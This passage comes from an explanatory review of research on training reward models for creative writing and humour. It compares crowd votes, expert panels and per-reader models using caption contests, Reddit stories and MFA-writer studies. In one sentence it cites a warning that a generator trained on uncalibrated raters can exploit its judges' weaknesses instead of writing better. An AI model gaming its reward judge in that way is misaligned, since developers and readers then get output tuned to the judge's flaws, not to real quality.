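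The ranking of the model and the top experts is uncertain. The experts were well-known cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts with little time, so the study gave them one pair of each kind for 50 cartoons. The majority vote's 84.0% has a standard error of 5.2 points, so it can't be distinguished from the model's 84.7%. Mankoff's 85.3% cannot come from 50 pairs, since 43 correct answers would make 86%, and its standard error of 2.9 points implies about 150 judgments.

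The experts and the model also had different tasks. The experts were told to pick the funniest caption, with no mention of the voters, while the model was trained to predict the voters' choices. "Expert-level" therefore means that the model matches the crowd about as often as the experts' own opinions do. On the closer pairs, two randomly chosen experts agreed 67.7% of the time, but an expert agreed with the crowd only 61.6% of the time, so the experts may share some preferences that the crowd does not.

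The fine-tuned model is also well ahead of o3, which scored highest on the wider pairs in the tests by Vural and colleagues. The general-purpose models in both comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current ones would do without training on the votes.

### What a high score leaves open

The test cartoons came from the same contest as the training cartoons, so the model's 84.7% accuracy is good evidence that it learned this crowd's taste but no evidence that other people share it.

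A rough calculation suggests that fine-tuning might improve predictions much less for another audience than for the voters. Zhang and colleagues' Prolific workers picked the higher-ranking caption about 61% of the time. If the model and a worker err independently, the fine-tuned model, which predicts the voters with 84.7% accuracy, would agree with the worker on 0.847 × 0.61 + 0.153 × 0.39 = 58% of pairs. The prompted model, at 71.3%, would agree on 55%. The gain would be about three points in predicting the workers, compared with 13 in predicting the voters. Real errors probably overlap on difficult pairs, which would raise both agreement rates, and only tests on other audiences can measure the actual gain.

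Zhou and colleagues accept the objection. They say their preference data reflects the taste of a specific audience and warn that the findings may not carry over to other kinds of humour, especially in other cultures. They think this strengthens the case for learning from votes, because it means developers need data from many more audiences. They expect language models to have the same problem with other groups, and they expect the same remedy to work.

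This reply is consistent with the view, which does not require the voters to represent everyone. A magazine that wants captions for its own contest could reasonably accept it as it stands. It is less useful to the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, whose users don't all belong to one group and may not say which group they resemble.

Repeating the exercise for a new audience would also take more ratings than the term "small-scale" in the paper's subtitle suggests. The training set is small, at 5,580 pairs, but each pair relies on average ratings from a contest that collects roughly 780,000 ratings per cartoon, or more than 200 million for 279 cartoons. A new audience would not have to supply that many, since most of those ratings went to captions outside the training pairs. Somebody would still have to find captions whose popularity with the new audience clearly differed, which means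 collecting ratings for many captions that never become part of a pair. Zhou and colleagues themselves call it prohibitively difficult to gather comparable data for every culture, creative field and individual taste.

### Turning Reddit votes into story preferences

The largest test of the view outside the caption contest uses short stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs from r/WritingPrompts, which has 18.9 million subscribers and more than a million stories. The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from 2023 onwards, so the two sets are separate and a language model is less likely to have seen the test stories in its original training.

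Reddit upvotes are a rougher measure than contest ratings. Readers don't rate every story, and a story can collect votes because it appeared early or because many people happened to see it. Fein and colleagues applied several filters to reduce these effects:

- They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.
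- They paired two stories only if the loser had at least 25% fewer upvotes than the winner.
- They required the winner to be the later of the two, so that it could not owe its lead to having been online longer.
- They removed pairs until the winner was the longer story as often as the shorter one. Before this step, the winner was longer in 65% of pairs.

The filters made a large difference. Fein and colleagues trained the same small reward model on looser versions of the data and tested it on the filtered test set. With 395,000 pairs and no rule about posting order, accuracy levelled off at about 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that followed the rule but had no correction for length, it levelled off at about 70%, and the model usually picked the longer story. The 43,827 filtered pairs gave better results than either. The test pairs had passed the same filters, which favours the filtered training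 set, but the experiment still shows that a model can learn less from a million loosely filtered pairs than from a few tens of thousands of carefully filtered ones.

Filtering also changes what the votes measure. If readers on the forum enjoy longer stories, balancing the lengths removes part of their taste along with the bias. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge the same effect in their own corrections. The rule about posting order can't remove every advantage of visibility. A later story may still win because its author has a following or because a few early votes moved it up the page.

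Fein and colleagues compared reward models trained on these pairs with general-purpose language models that were only prompted. In some prompts they listed qualities such as imagery and tension, and in others they asked directly which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. For each family of models they kept the prompt that worked best on a sample of the training data.

| Judge | Accuracy on LitBench |
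|---|---|
| Best trained reward models | 78% |
| Trained model that reasons before choosing | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

The trained models had eight billion parameters or fewer, making them much smaller than the proprietary judges they beat. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78% after training, while the untrained Llama in the table scored 58%. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1 (2026)*, an entry in an annual competition for language-processing systems, reports a similar result for jokes. Predictors trained on paired votes matched people's choices in their own dataset more reliably than a language model that was simply asked which joke was better.

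The effect of reasoning is harder to interpret. Explanations helped GPT-4o predict the caption voters' choices, but training the story judges to write out their reasoning before choosing made them worse. However, the caption model received finished explanations from a stronger model, while the story judges had to write their own. The contrast also fits the finding that written criteria work better for jokes than for stories.

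*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports newer LitBench scores for reward models that anyone can download. Six existing models scored between 57.4% and 69.8%. The paper's own best model reached 69.6%, although its training data included LitBench pairs as well as material on coding, mathematics, safety and general assistance. The models that Fein and colleagues trained only on the forum's votes scored higher, at 78%. The systems differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but specialised training still has a clear lead over general-purpose reward models in predicting one crowd's preferences.

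### Who the forum's voters are, and a check with other readers

The 78% reflects a recognisable taste. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs closely and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or some wordplay. In one, a tyrant queen defeats her opponents by being absurdly polite. Losing stories tended to be dry or confusing, but grammatical mistakes did not set them apart. Someone writing for the forum would have reason to want a reward model trained on these votes, though a writer of quiet realist fiction could reasonably object to it.

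Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and state that their data "reflect the consensus preferences of these groups". Those reports cover Reddit as a whole, however, and the users who read and vote on amateur fiction may differ from the rest. Fein and colleagues also note that people upvote for reasons besides enjoyment, including altruism and a wish to express their individuality.

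Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they tested their reward model with new readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked the stories in each set. They showed the best- and worst-ranked stories as pairs to 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain, and 10 to 13 of them judged each pair. The workers chose the story the reward model ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest untrained judge on the Reddit stories, did no better than chance.

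This is evidence that people outside the forum share some of its taste, because the readers were new and language models had written the stories. But the effect is modest for such a favourable test. The workers compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of 64, and they still preferred the lowest-scored one in about two cases out of five. Stories that one or two models write for the same prompt may be very similar, which would make it hard for readers to choose between them. Disagreement among the workers would also pull the figure towards 50%.

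### StoryReward and its few reader votes

A "human preference" dataset may contain little data from readers. In a larger project, *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models named StoryReward on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Only about 6,000 of those pairs depend on what an audience did. They come from Douban, a Chinese website with a large literary section, and the preferred story in each pair is the one with more readers. Readership is an indirect measure of taste, since people decide whether to open a story before they know if they will like it.

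The researchers produced the other pairs in different ways. For about 30,000, they used a human writer's story as the winner and had a language model rewrite it with deliberate flaws, such as a worse ending, to make the loser. For another 10,000, two models continued the same story, and the winner was the continuation by the model that had seen the human author's version. The researchers checked the assumption behind each of these two methods on just 20 examples. For the remaining 54,000 or so, one language model wrote both stories and another chose between them.

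Their benchmark, StoryRMB, is also not based directly on a reader vote. A high score shows agreement with rankings made by language models and human annotators. The benchmark contains 1,133 items, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Four language models ranked the stories. Where the models broadly agreed, human annotators checked the result, and where they disagreed strongly, the annotators ranked the stories themselves.

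StoryReward's version based on the Chinese model Qwen scored 75.0%, up from 53.5% before training. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. The version based on Meta's Llama improved from 24.3% to 61.4%, still below GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 3. Several general-purpose reward models did worse than guessing. Existing judges were also less accurate when a human had written the preferred story, and Xia and colleagues conclude that these judges tend to favour machine-written fiction. A developer who replaced readers' votes with such a judge would be training a model on preferences that few readers expressed.

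The researchers then tested the models in best-of-N sampling. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and two annotators ranked them, with a senior annotator settling disagreements. The Qwen-based StoryReward picked a higher-ranked story than each of five general-purpose reward models did for 68% to 75% of premises, and a lower-ranked one for 14% to 26%.

Those large margins suggest that training on stories helps a model choose stories. They provide little evidence about learning from an audience, because about 94% of the training pairs record no reader's choice. Training a second version without the 6,000 Douban pairs would show how much the readers' choices contributed.

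## The view that expert readers should set the standard

Other researchers think that judging writing takes training, and that models should learn what good prose is from people with that training. The goal is to capture these experts' own preferences, whereas the 94% scored by the *New Yorker*'s former cartoon editor measured how well he predicted other people's votes.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, consider writing quality subjective but still a matter of expertise. They warn that feedback from uncalibrated raters, human or machine, can lead a generator to exploit its judges' weaknesses instead of writing better. Supporters of this view also say that trained readers agree with one another more than general readers do, notice clichés, and can explain their preferences. The last point is consistent with earlier work by Spangher and colleagues, in which written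 criteria accounted for curators' selections better than for community votes.

### The New Yorker as a measure of fiction

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of the approach. It adapted the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, a psychological test of how people come up with ideas, into 14 yes-or-no tests of a finished story's fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten creative writers applied them to 48 stories by professional authors and language models. The models' stories passed between a third and a tenth as many tests as the professionals' did. When language models applied the same tests, none of the models' answers correlated positively with the experts'.

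The professional stories came from *The New Yorker*, so the magazine's fiction editors had selected them before any expert read them. Later researchers have kept the magazine as their standard. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a collection of creativity tests, gives a model the plots of 12 *New Yorker* stories and asks for a "New Yorker-style story" based on each. Of the 14 questions, it uses only those on which the experts had agreed at least moderately and an AI judge had proved an adequate substitute for them. This makes the scores more reliable, but it also leaves out the aspects of creativity that experts disagree about.

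Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, calls *The New Yorker* a gold standard and leaves out amateur forums such as r/WritingPrompts, the source of LitBench's votes. Sui gave 28 language models the opening of a published story and measured how predictable the author's next sentence was to each model, compared with one the model generated. The author's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising. The gap was wider for *New Yorker* fiction than for stories from writing workshops, and less predictable writing tended to get higher quality scores, up to a point. If experts value surprise, this helps explain why they dislike machine-written fiction, but it doesn't show that other readers want as much surprise as the magazine's editors do.

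### One experiment with two groups of readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the most direct comparison of expert and general readers. In the study, 28 writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Junot Díaz, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers came from leading American programmes that award the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), usually the highest degree in creative writing. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions as the writers, which contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the excerpt should cover.

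Three writers imitated each author, and the researchers paired every human excerpt with one from a model, making 150 pairs. The 28 writers served as the expert readers but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates recruited through Prolific. None of the readers knew which excerpt a model had written. For each pair, three experts and 19 general readers chose which excerpt was better written, and the same number of each chose which was closer to the original author's style.

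In the second part of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors from the list. They paired each copy's excerpt with each of the three human imitations of that author. Three experts and 21 general readers judged each pair on each question. The two parts produced 10,920 judgments.

| Task and AI method | Experts: odds ratio | Experts choosing AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers choosing AI |
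|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Experts judging quality chose the fine-tuned AI's excerpt over the human one 57.8% of the time, so its odds of being chosen were 0.578 / 0.422 = 1.37. The human excerpt's odds were 0.422 / 0.578 = 0.73. Dividing the AI's odds by the human's gives an odds ratio of 1.87. A ratio above 1 favours the AI, and a ratio below 1 favours the human writers.

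This ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, because one excerpt's win is the other's loss, so it makes preferences look stronger than they are. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' ratios for prompted text as six- to eightfold preferences for human writing, but on quality the experts chose the human excerpt about 2.7 times as often as the AI's. That is still a strong preference, and the general readers leaned the other way on the same pairs.

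GPT-4o allows the cleanest comparison between prompting and fine-tuning because it is the only model tested with both. When the researchers only prompted it, experts chose its writing on quality 19% of the time and general readers 62%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 58% and 70%. Fine-tuning therefore raised experts' preference for its writing far more than general readers', although the fine-tuned comparison covers only 30 of the 50 authors. An earlier analysis with fewer general readers found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, but the difference is clear with 516 readers.

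The experts' preference for the fine-tuned writing is less certain than the general readers'. It is based on 270 judgments, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to about 52% to 63% of choices. All three models also date from 2024, so the results don't show how experts would judge current models' prompted prose.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports higher figures for the same experts, who preferred human writing in 82.7% of prompted cases and AI writing in 62% of fine-tuned ones. These percentages correspond to 124 of 150 pairs and 56 of 90, so the paper probably counts each pair once, by the majority of its three experts. Counting this way raises the preference for human writing from 73% of individual judgments to 83% of pairs.

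### What a reward model could learn from each group

For prompted text, a reward model would learn to prefer human writing from the experts' votes and AI writing from the general readers' votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the experts' choices on quality put the AI's writing 0.98 below the human writing on average, and the general readers' choices put it 0.30 above. If a developer pooled all 3,300 votes, the 2,850 from general readers would outweigh the 450 from experts, and the AI would win 53% of the votes.

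The experts also agreed with one another more often than the general readers did when judging the quality of prompted text. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers. Given how often each group chose the AI, two experts would make the same choice on about 77% of pairs, compared with 60% by chance, and two general readers would do so on about 55%, compared with 51% by chance.

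Because of this disagreement, a reward model that doesn't know who is voting could predict at most about 87% of the experts' individual choices and 66% of the general readers', even with unlimited data.

Averages are much easier to learn. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely one panel's average would match that of another panel of the same size:

reliability = kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ)

Here k is the number of readers, and κ is kappa, used in place of the correlation between two readers' votes. Reliability is 0.68 for three experts and 0.62 for 19 general readers, and about 24 general readers would match the three experts. The costs are similar. The researchers paid experts $7.50 per quality judgment, or $22.50 for three. General readers earned about $15 an hour, so 19 of them would cost about $24 if each comparison took five minutes.

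The experts' higher agreement is thus a practical advantage, because a developer needs fewer of their votes to learn their average preference, but it isn't evidence that their taste is better. The general readers' kappa of 0.08 doesn't prove that they chose carelessly, since clusters of readers with opposing tastes could also produce it. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations, which should have removed some careless votes.

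### Clichés and reasons

Both groups had to justify each choice in a few sentences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a text was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, a character's inner life, imagery and syntax, and quoted phrases to support their points. In one GPT-4o excerpt, weeks stretch out like an overcooked noodle and a character treats email subject lines like tarot cards. Two of the three experts separately objected to the first simile, and two objected to the second.

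Such comments are more useful to a developer than a vote alone because they identify the phrase that needs changing. But the contrast between the groups is partly due to the question they were asked. The instructions for judging quality listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as things to consider, and defined fluency as natural and smooth writing, so general readers who praised a text for flowing well were following the instructions.

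Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured the clichés in each excerpt. A language model listed possible clichés, two of the researchers checked the list separately, and only phrases that both accepted counted. The team then ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those with high Pangram scores, but general readers were not.

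Clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices, and all three measured features of style together accounted for about a quarter. After fine-tuning, the share due to clichés fell to 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The experts evidently noticed clichés, but most of the link has some other explanation. They may have disliked qualities that nobody measured, and may also have marked the AI's writing down because they recognised it as AI, as people whose living depends on writing might.

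The reversal after fine-tuning fits either explanation, because fine-tuning removed both the clichés and the signs of a machine author. Randomly labeling excerpts "human" or "AI" would help separate the two. If experts rated excerpts lower when they were labeled "AI", part of their apparent taste would be an objection to AI authorship.

### A reward model trained on expert edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues built a reward model from experts' edits instead of their votes. MFA-trained writers had edited 1,282 paragraphs by language models to remove clichés, overwriting and needless explanation, and had scored both versions from 1 to 10. The researchers treated each edited paragraph as better than its original. They trained a small model on 1,000 of the pairs to choose the better paragraph and predict the scores.

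The Writing Quality Benchmark contains 4,729 judgments from five datasets. Experts made the judgments in four of them. The fifth, LM Arena, consists of public votes on chatbots' answers.

| Dataset | Judges | Pairs | Reward model | GPT-4o, prompted | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Experts | 1,120 | 99.8% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | Experts | 144 | 80.6% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
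| LAMP test | Experts | 1,206 | 72.6% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Experts | 300 | 67.3% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | Public | 1,959 | 51.0% | 55.4% | 48.4% |

The reward model's overall score of 74.3% is the plain average of its scores on the five datasets. It averaged 80% on the four expert datasets but did no better than guessing on the public's votes. A model can evidently learn a good deal about what experts prefer without learning what the public prefers. However, every judge found the public's votes hard to predict. The best score was o3's 59.6%, so some of the shortfall probably reflects disagreement among the voters. LM Arena's answers also run to as many as 2,500 words, far longer than the paragraphs the reward model was trained on.

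The expert scores also need careful interpretation. Synthetic Mirror pairs human writing with AI writing, and Pangram, which does not assess quality, got every pair right. A perfect score therefore shows only that a judge can tell human writing from AI writing and favours the human. GPT-4o scored 7.5% because it nearly always chose the AI's text. Style Mimic is a better test of literary judgment because people wrote both texts in each pair, an acclaimed author and an MFA writer imitating that author. The reward model scored 67.3% on it. GPT-4o matched that with five worked examples, and OpenAI's o1 scored 68.7% with none.

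The researchers then used the reward model for best-of-N sampling. A language model produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and nine professional writers ranked the highest-scoring version against a randomly chosen edit and the original. The highest-scoring version had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original. The writers agreed with the reward model on 66% of comparisons, and on 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. This is good evidence that the model's taste carries over to new texts. But the researchers recruited the nine writers through the mailing lists of leading MFA programmes, so the test doesn't show that readers with other training would agree with the model.

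In a later version, the researchers based some of the training scores directly on literary prestige. They wanted the model to recognise human writing that was better than anything in its training data, so they added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors and gave each the maximum score of 10. They also added 80 paragraphs that MFA students had published in literary magazines and gave each 7.5. No reader had rated these paragraphs, so the scores in effect reflected the choices of prize juries and magazine editors. The retrained model then rated award-winning authors above every language model, as one would expect given these scores.

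### A newspaper's readers take the test

In March 2026 *The New York Times* published a quiz that offered a similar comparison to a much larger audience. Readers chose between passages by five well-known authors and Claude Opus 4.5's version of each. According to the essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, the newspaper had shown Claude each human passage and asked it to write a version in its own voice. Half the readers preferred Cormac McCarthy's passage to Claude's, 51% preferred Ursula K. Le Guin's, 52% Elizabeth Bishop's and 56% Hilary Mantel's, but only 35% preferred Carl Sagan's.

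Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the quiz as independent support for their findings, saying that more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI's text. The average of the five results is 51%, so the 54% must be based on a different count or taken at a different time. The AI leads on that average only because of the Sagan passage. Across the other four passages, readers preferred the human author 52% of the time.

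The participants selected themselves twice, first by reading the newspaper and then by opening a quiz about AI. They may have been trying to spot the AI's writing, and some will have recognised famous passages. The result therefore doesn't show what the public prefers, or even what the newspaper's subscribers prefer.

Read's critique of such quizzes, *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, offers some support for the expert view. It cites a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which people trying to tell AI poems from human ones were right 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts find the AI's simpler poems easier to understand and mistake the complexity of human poems for incoherence produced by AI. According to Read, people first guess which text a person wrote and then prefer that one. If so, a blind vote would reflect their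 beliefs about AI style more than their taste, and those beliefs may soon change. Experts can make the same kind of guess, but more accurately.

The essay on the quiz also complicates the claim that experts are special because they can give reasons. Its author, who has no literary training, preferred all five human passages and defended them in detail, noting, for instance, that McCarthy can compare war to stone because both endure and both existed before people did. But a commenter defended Claude's answer to Mantel in just as much detail, finding several layers of meaning in its lines about a letter. Good reasons help other people understand a preference, but here they supported opposite choices.

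### Experts as an audience of their own

The experts in the imitation study were a narrow group. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 27 of the 28 had an MFA or were studying for one, and the other had a doctorate in English. They were between 25 and 35 years old. All lived in the United States, because the university couldn't easily pay people without American tax numbers. They did vary in gender and ethnicity, which the researchers say guards against a narrow point of view.

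The experts' agreement may come partly from shared schooling. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who traced how American writing programmes taught "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s and "find your voice" in the following decades. McGurl connects these slogans to changing beliefs about identity, class and labour. The experts' explanations echo both slogans. One expert preferred a human imitation of Díaz because it "shows" where the AI's version "tells", and others praised the fine-tuned models for their distinctive narrative voices. The experts had also written the human excerpts, so they were comparing AI output with the work of colleagues who had similar training.

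Supporters can answer that expertise consists of shared training, and that nobody discounts doctors' agreement because they learned from the same textbooks. But short stories have no equivalent of the later tests that can show a diagnosis was wrong. Asking readers trained in a different tradition, such as editors in Lagos or Seoul, to judge the same pairs would at least show whether the agreement extends beyond American programmes.

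Defenders of the panel also point to its influence. Members have since won prestigious fellowships, edited literary magazines and signed contracts with major publishers, and most of the 20 young writers whom *The New Yorker* singled out in 2010 had MFAs. The experts' taste therefore matters to anyone who wants to publish literary fiction. Their success is weaker evidence that the taste is correct, because programmes, magazines and prize juries choose from one another's graduates and contributors.

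Another objection is that most people who buy fiction are not experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept this when they discuss copyright law, where the question is whether AI writing could replace authors' books in the market. There they give weight to the general readers, who they say are closer to the book-buying public. That group is also limited, since its members were native-born American and British residents with college degrees and perfect records on Prolific. Even so, a company that sells romance novels would have little reason to train its model on the preferences of 28 literary writers.

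The best reply to this objection comes from the experiment. General readers liked the prompted writing and experts didn't, but both groups liked the fine-tuned writing, and general readers liked it more than the prompted writing. Aiming for a standard that experts accept may therefore lose little approval from other readers, while aiming only to please general readers risks producing prose that experts reject. The reply is incomplete because the fine-tuned models were trained on acclaimed authors' books, not on experts' votes. The reward model that was trained on experts' edits predicted the public's choices no better than chance.

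Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the experts after revealing which excerpts were AI-generated. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own expertise. Others decided that the value of writing lies more in the process and intention behind it than in the quality of the finished text. A reward model trained on blind choices can't learn that preference, because the judges don't know who wrote either text or why.

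## The view that taste belongs to groups and individuals

Other researchers doubt that any one group, whether a crowd of voters or a panel of experts, can set a standard for everyone. When two careful readers prefer different stories, these researchers treat the disagreement as information about what each reader values, and argue that a single quality score misrepresents both readers. Supporters call this view perspectivism. A developer who accepted it would record who cast each vote and fit a separate model to each reader, or at least specify which community the model is judging for.

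### From Kant to Bourdieu

David Hume argued in 1757 that the shared verdict of practised and unprejudiced critics sets the standard of taste, which is close to the view that expert readers should decide. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant argued that a person who calls a wine pleasant means only that it pleases them, while a person who calls a poem beautiful speaks as if everyone ought to agree, even though no rule or proof could make them. Kant considered this demand legitimate because all people judge with the same mental faculties. His claim is about what people may ask of one another, so a survey in which they disagree doesn't refute it. But a developer can't use it to find out which poem deserves everyone's agreement.

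In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used surveys of French people to argue that preferences in music, painting and food depend on education and social origin. He also argued that the taste of the educated classes passes for good taste because those classes have the standing to define it.

*Literary tastes are as heritable as other human phenotypes* compared the library loans of Danish twins and found that literary taste is moderately heritable, about as much as most human traits, which complicates a purely social explanation. Circumstances the twins did not share explained considerably more of the remaining variation than circumstances they did share, such as the family home. This fits better with the idea that taste belongs to individuals than with the idea that parents hand down the taste of their class, since even siblings who grow up together come to like different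 books.

### A separate model for each reader

Some studies find that readers prefer AI-written stories to human ones, and others find the opposite. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, proposed that the readers explain much of the difference. They combined five public datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and described how much reader j values a text x with a weighted sum:

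U_j(x) = w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + w_j17·x_17

Here x_1 to x_17 measure features of the text, such as average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how much the mood changes. Each weight w is how much one feature matters to reader j.

A single score can hide differences between readers' preferences, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Reader A gives suspense a weight of 2 and imagery a weight of 1, and reader B does the reverse. Story x has 3 units of suspense and 1 of imagery, story y has 1 and 3, and story z has 2.1 of each. Reader A values the three stories at 7, 5 and 6.3, and reader B values them at 5, 7 and 6.3. The averages are 6, 6 and 6.3, so a single score puts z first, although it is neither reader's favourite.

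The formula's weights cannot be negative, so readers can differ in how much they value each feature, but none can prefer less of it. A text that scores higher on all 17 features would therefore please every reader more. Marco and colleagues used the formula only as a starting point. They added up each reader's ratings of a text, rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1, and listed every pair of texts that the reader had scored differently. For each reader, they then trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, to predict the preferred text from the differences in the 17 features. They treated the features that most improved the trees' decisions as the most important to that reader.

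A clustering program sorted the resulting 101 profiles into two groups without information about who the readers were. One group consisted mostly of lay readers, whose profiles emphasised sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other consisted mostly of experts, whose profiles emphasised the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and changes of mood.

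| Texts | Readers | Main cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 122 film synopses of about 80 words | 68 business students | Lay |
| 1,056 stories from short prompts | 10 crowd workers | Lay |
| 65 comic stories of 250–1,200 words, all from one prompt | 10 creative writing students | Split between the two |
| 180 film synopses of about 600 words | 6 literary scholars, editors and teachers | Expert |
| 48 stories of 1,000–2,400 words | 7 writers, writing professors and literary agents | Expert |

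### Differences between readers or between datasets

No dataset included both lay readers and experts. The two groups read different texts and used different rating forms, so the two clusters could reflect differences between the datasets as well as differences in taste.

Rhetorical variety, the number of kinds of rhetorical device in a text, averages about one in the 80-word synopses, for example, and about ten in the longest stories. A business student who loved rhetoric would have seen hardly any, so a model of that student's choices could not have learned the preference. The creative writing students fell between the clusters, but most of their stories were also between the synopses and the longest stories in length.

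Authorship is another complication. Experts chose the AI text in only 2% of comparisons among the longest stories, compared with the 50% expected if they were indifferent, and in 13% of comparisons among the 600-word synopses. The business students chose it in 58%. A random forest can predict the experts' choices well just by learning to tell human writing from machine writing. Its most important features would then be those that distinguish GPT-4's writing from that of Patricio Pron, the novelist who wrote the human synopses, and these may not be what the experts enjoyed. Language also helps identify the author, because Pron wrote in Spanish and half of GPT-4's synopses were in English.

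Some of the measurements are also doubtful. Marco and colleagues define vocabulary variety as the number of words divided by another count. This ratio can't be negative, but their published averages for the short synopses are −646 for human writers and −239 for the AI. They rely on those averages to conclude that lay readers like a rich vocabulary. Their measure of originality adds up the predictability of every word, so it depends heavily on length. The fact that it mattered about equally to both clusters is therefore weak evidence that both value originality.

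The importance scores also don't indicate whether a reader likes or dislikes a feature, so a reader who loves long sentences and one who hates them could have identical profiles. Marco and colleagues infer the direction from the average features of the texts each group preferred, but this means differences between the datasets again affect the result.

Trained and general readers may still be distinct groups. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that they disagreed about the same pairs of texts, which is better evidence than a comparison across datasets. But neither group is uniform. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists kappas of only 0.27 to 0.39 among the experts who applied tests of craft to the 48 longest stories. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models to reproduce individual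 experts' verdicts on those stories, and their method did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Sixty readers with a hundred choices each

Chung and colleagues avoided most of these problems by giving all their readers the same task and the same mixture of texts. They hired 60 people through the freelancing site Upwork. Each person answered a survey about their reading, then chose between the two passages in each of 100 pairs. Three people judged each set of 100 pairs, so the study covered 2,000 pairs.

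The average kappa within these groups of three was 0.14 (range −0.02 to 0.38), which means that two readers made the same choice on about 57% of pairs. The readers' descriptions of their own taste also had little in common. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.18 for the qualities they valued in a text, 0.15 for their reasons for reading and 0.06 for their favourite genres.

To see how the readers differed, Chung and colleagues had a language model extract recurring concepts from the passages and rate how strongly each passage showed them. After merging similar concepts they had 13:

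- family and relationships
- loss and grief
- conflict and survival
- social class
- suspense
- identity and transformation
- mixtures of genres or realities
- memory and time
- characterisation through dialogue
- genre conventions
- metaphor and personification
- repetition and fragmented sentences
- vivid sensory imagery

They then estimated how much each concept raised or lowered each reader's opinion of a passage. Unlike the profiles in Marco and colleagues' study, these weights can be negative, so they can show when one reader seeks out what another avoids. The 60 readers fell into ten clusters. Most were in large clusters with mild preferences, but one reader was alone in a cluster because they liked dialogue exceptionally strongly.

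Each reader's 13 weights are estimated from about 100 choices, so some of this variety would appear by chance even if all the readers had the same taste. Chung and colleagues checked the concepts by showing 21 outside workers two passages and a profile of a single choice between them. The workers could identify the preferred passage 90% of the time. This shows that the concepts describe passages well, but it doesn't show whether a reader's overall profile would stay the same over another 100 choices.

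The survey answers did little to predict readers' choices. The best method that used them was 63% accurate at predicting the choices of readers it had not seen before, and most of the others were close to guessing. The answers did sometimes fit the choices. For example, all nine readers in one cluster said they enjoyed crime fiction, mysteries or thrillers, and their choices favoured suspense. Even so, asking a chatbot's users to tick their favourite genres would reveal little about which of two passages they would like.

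### How much the personal models learned

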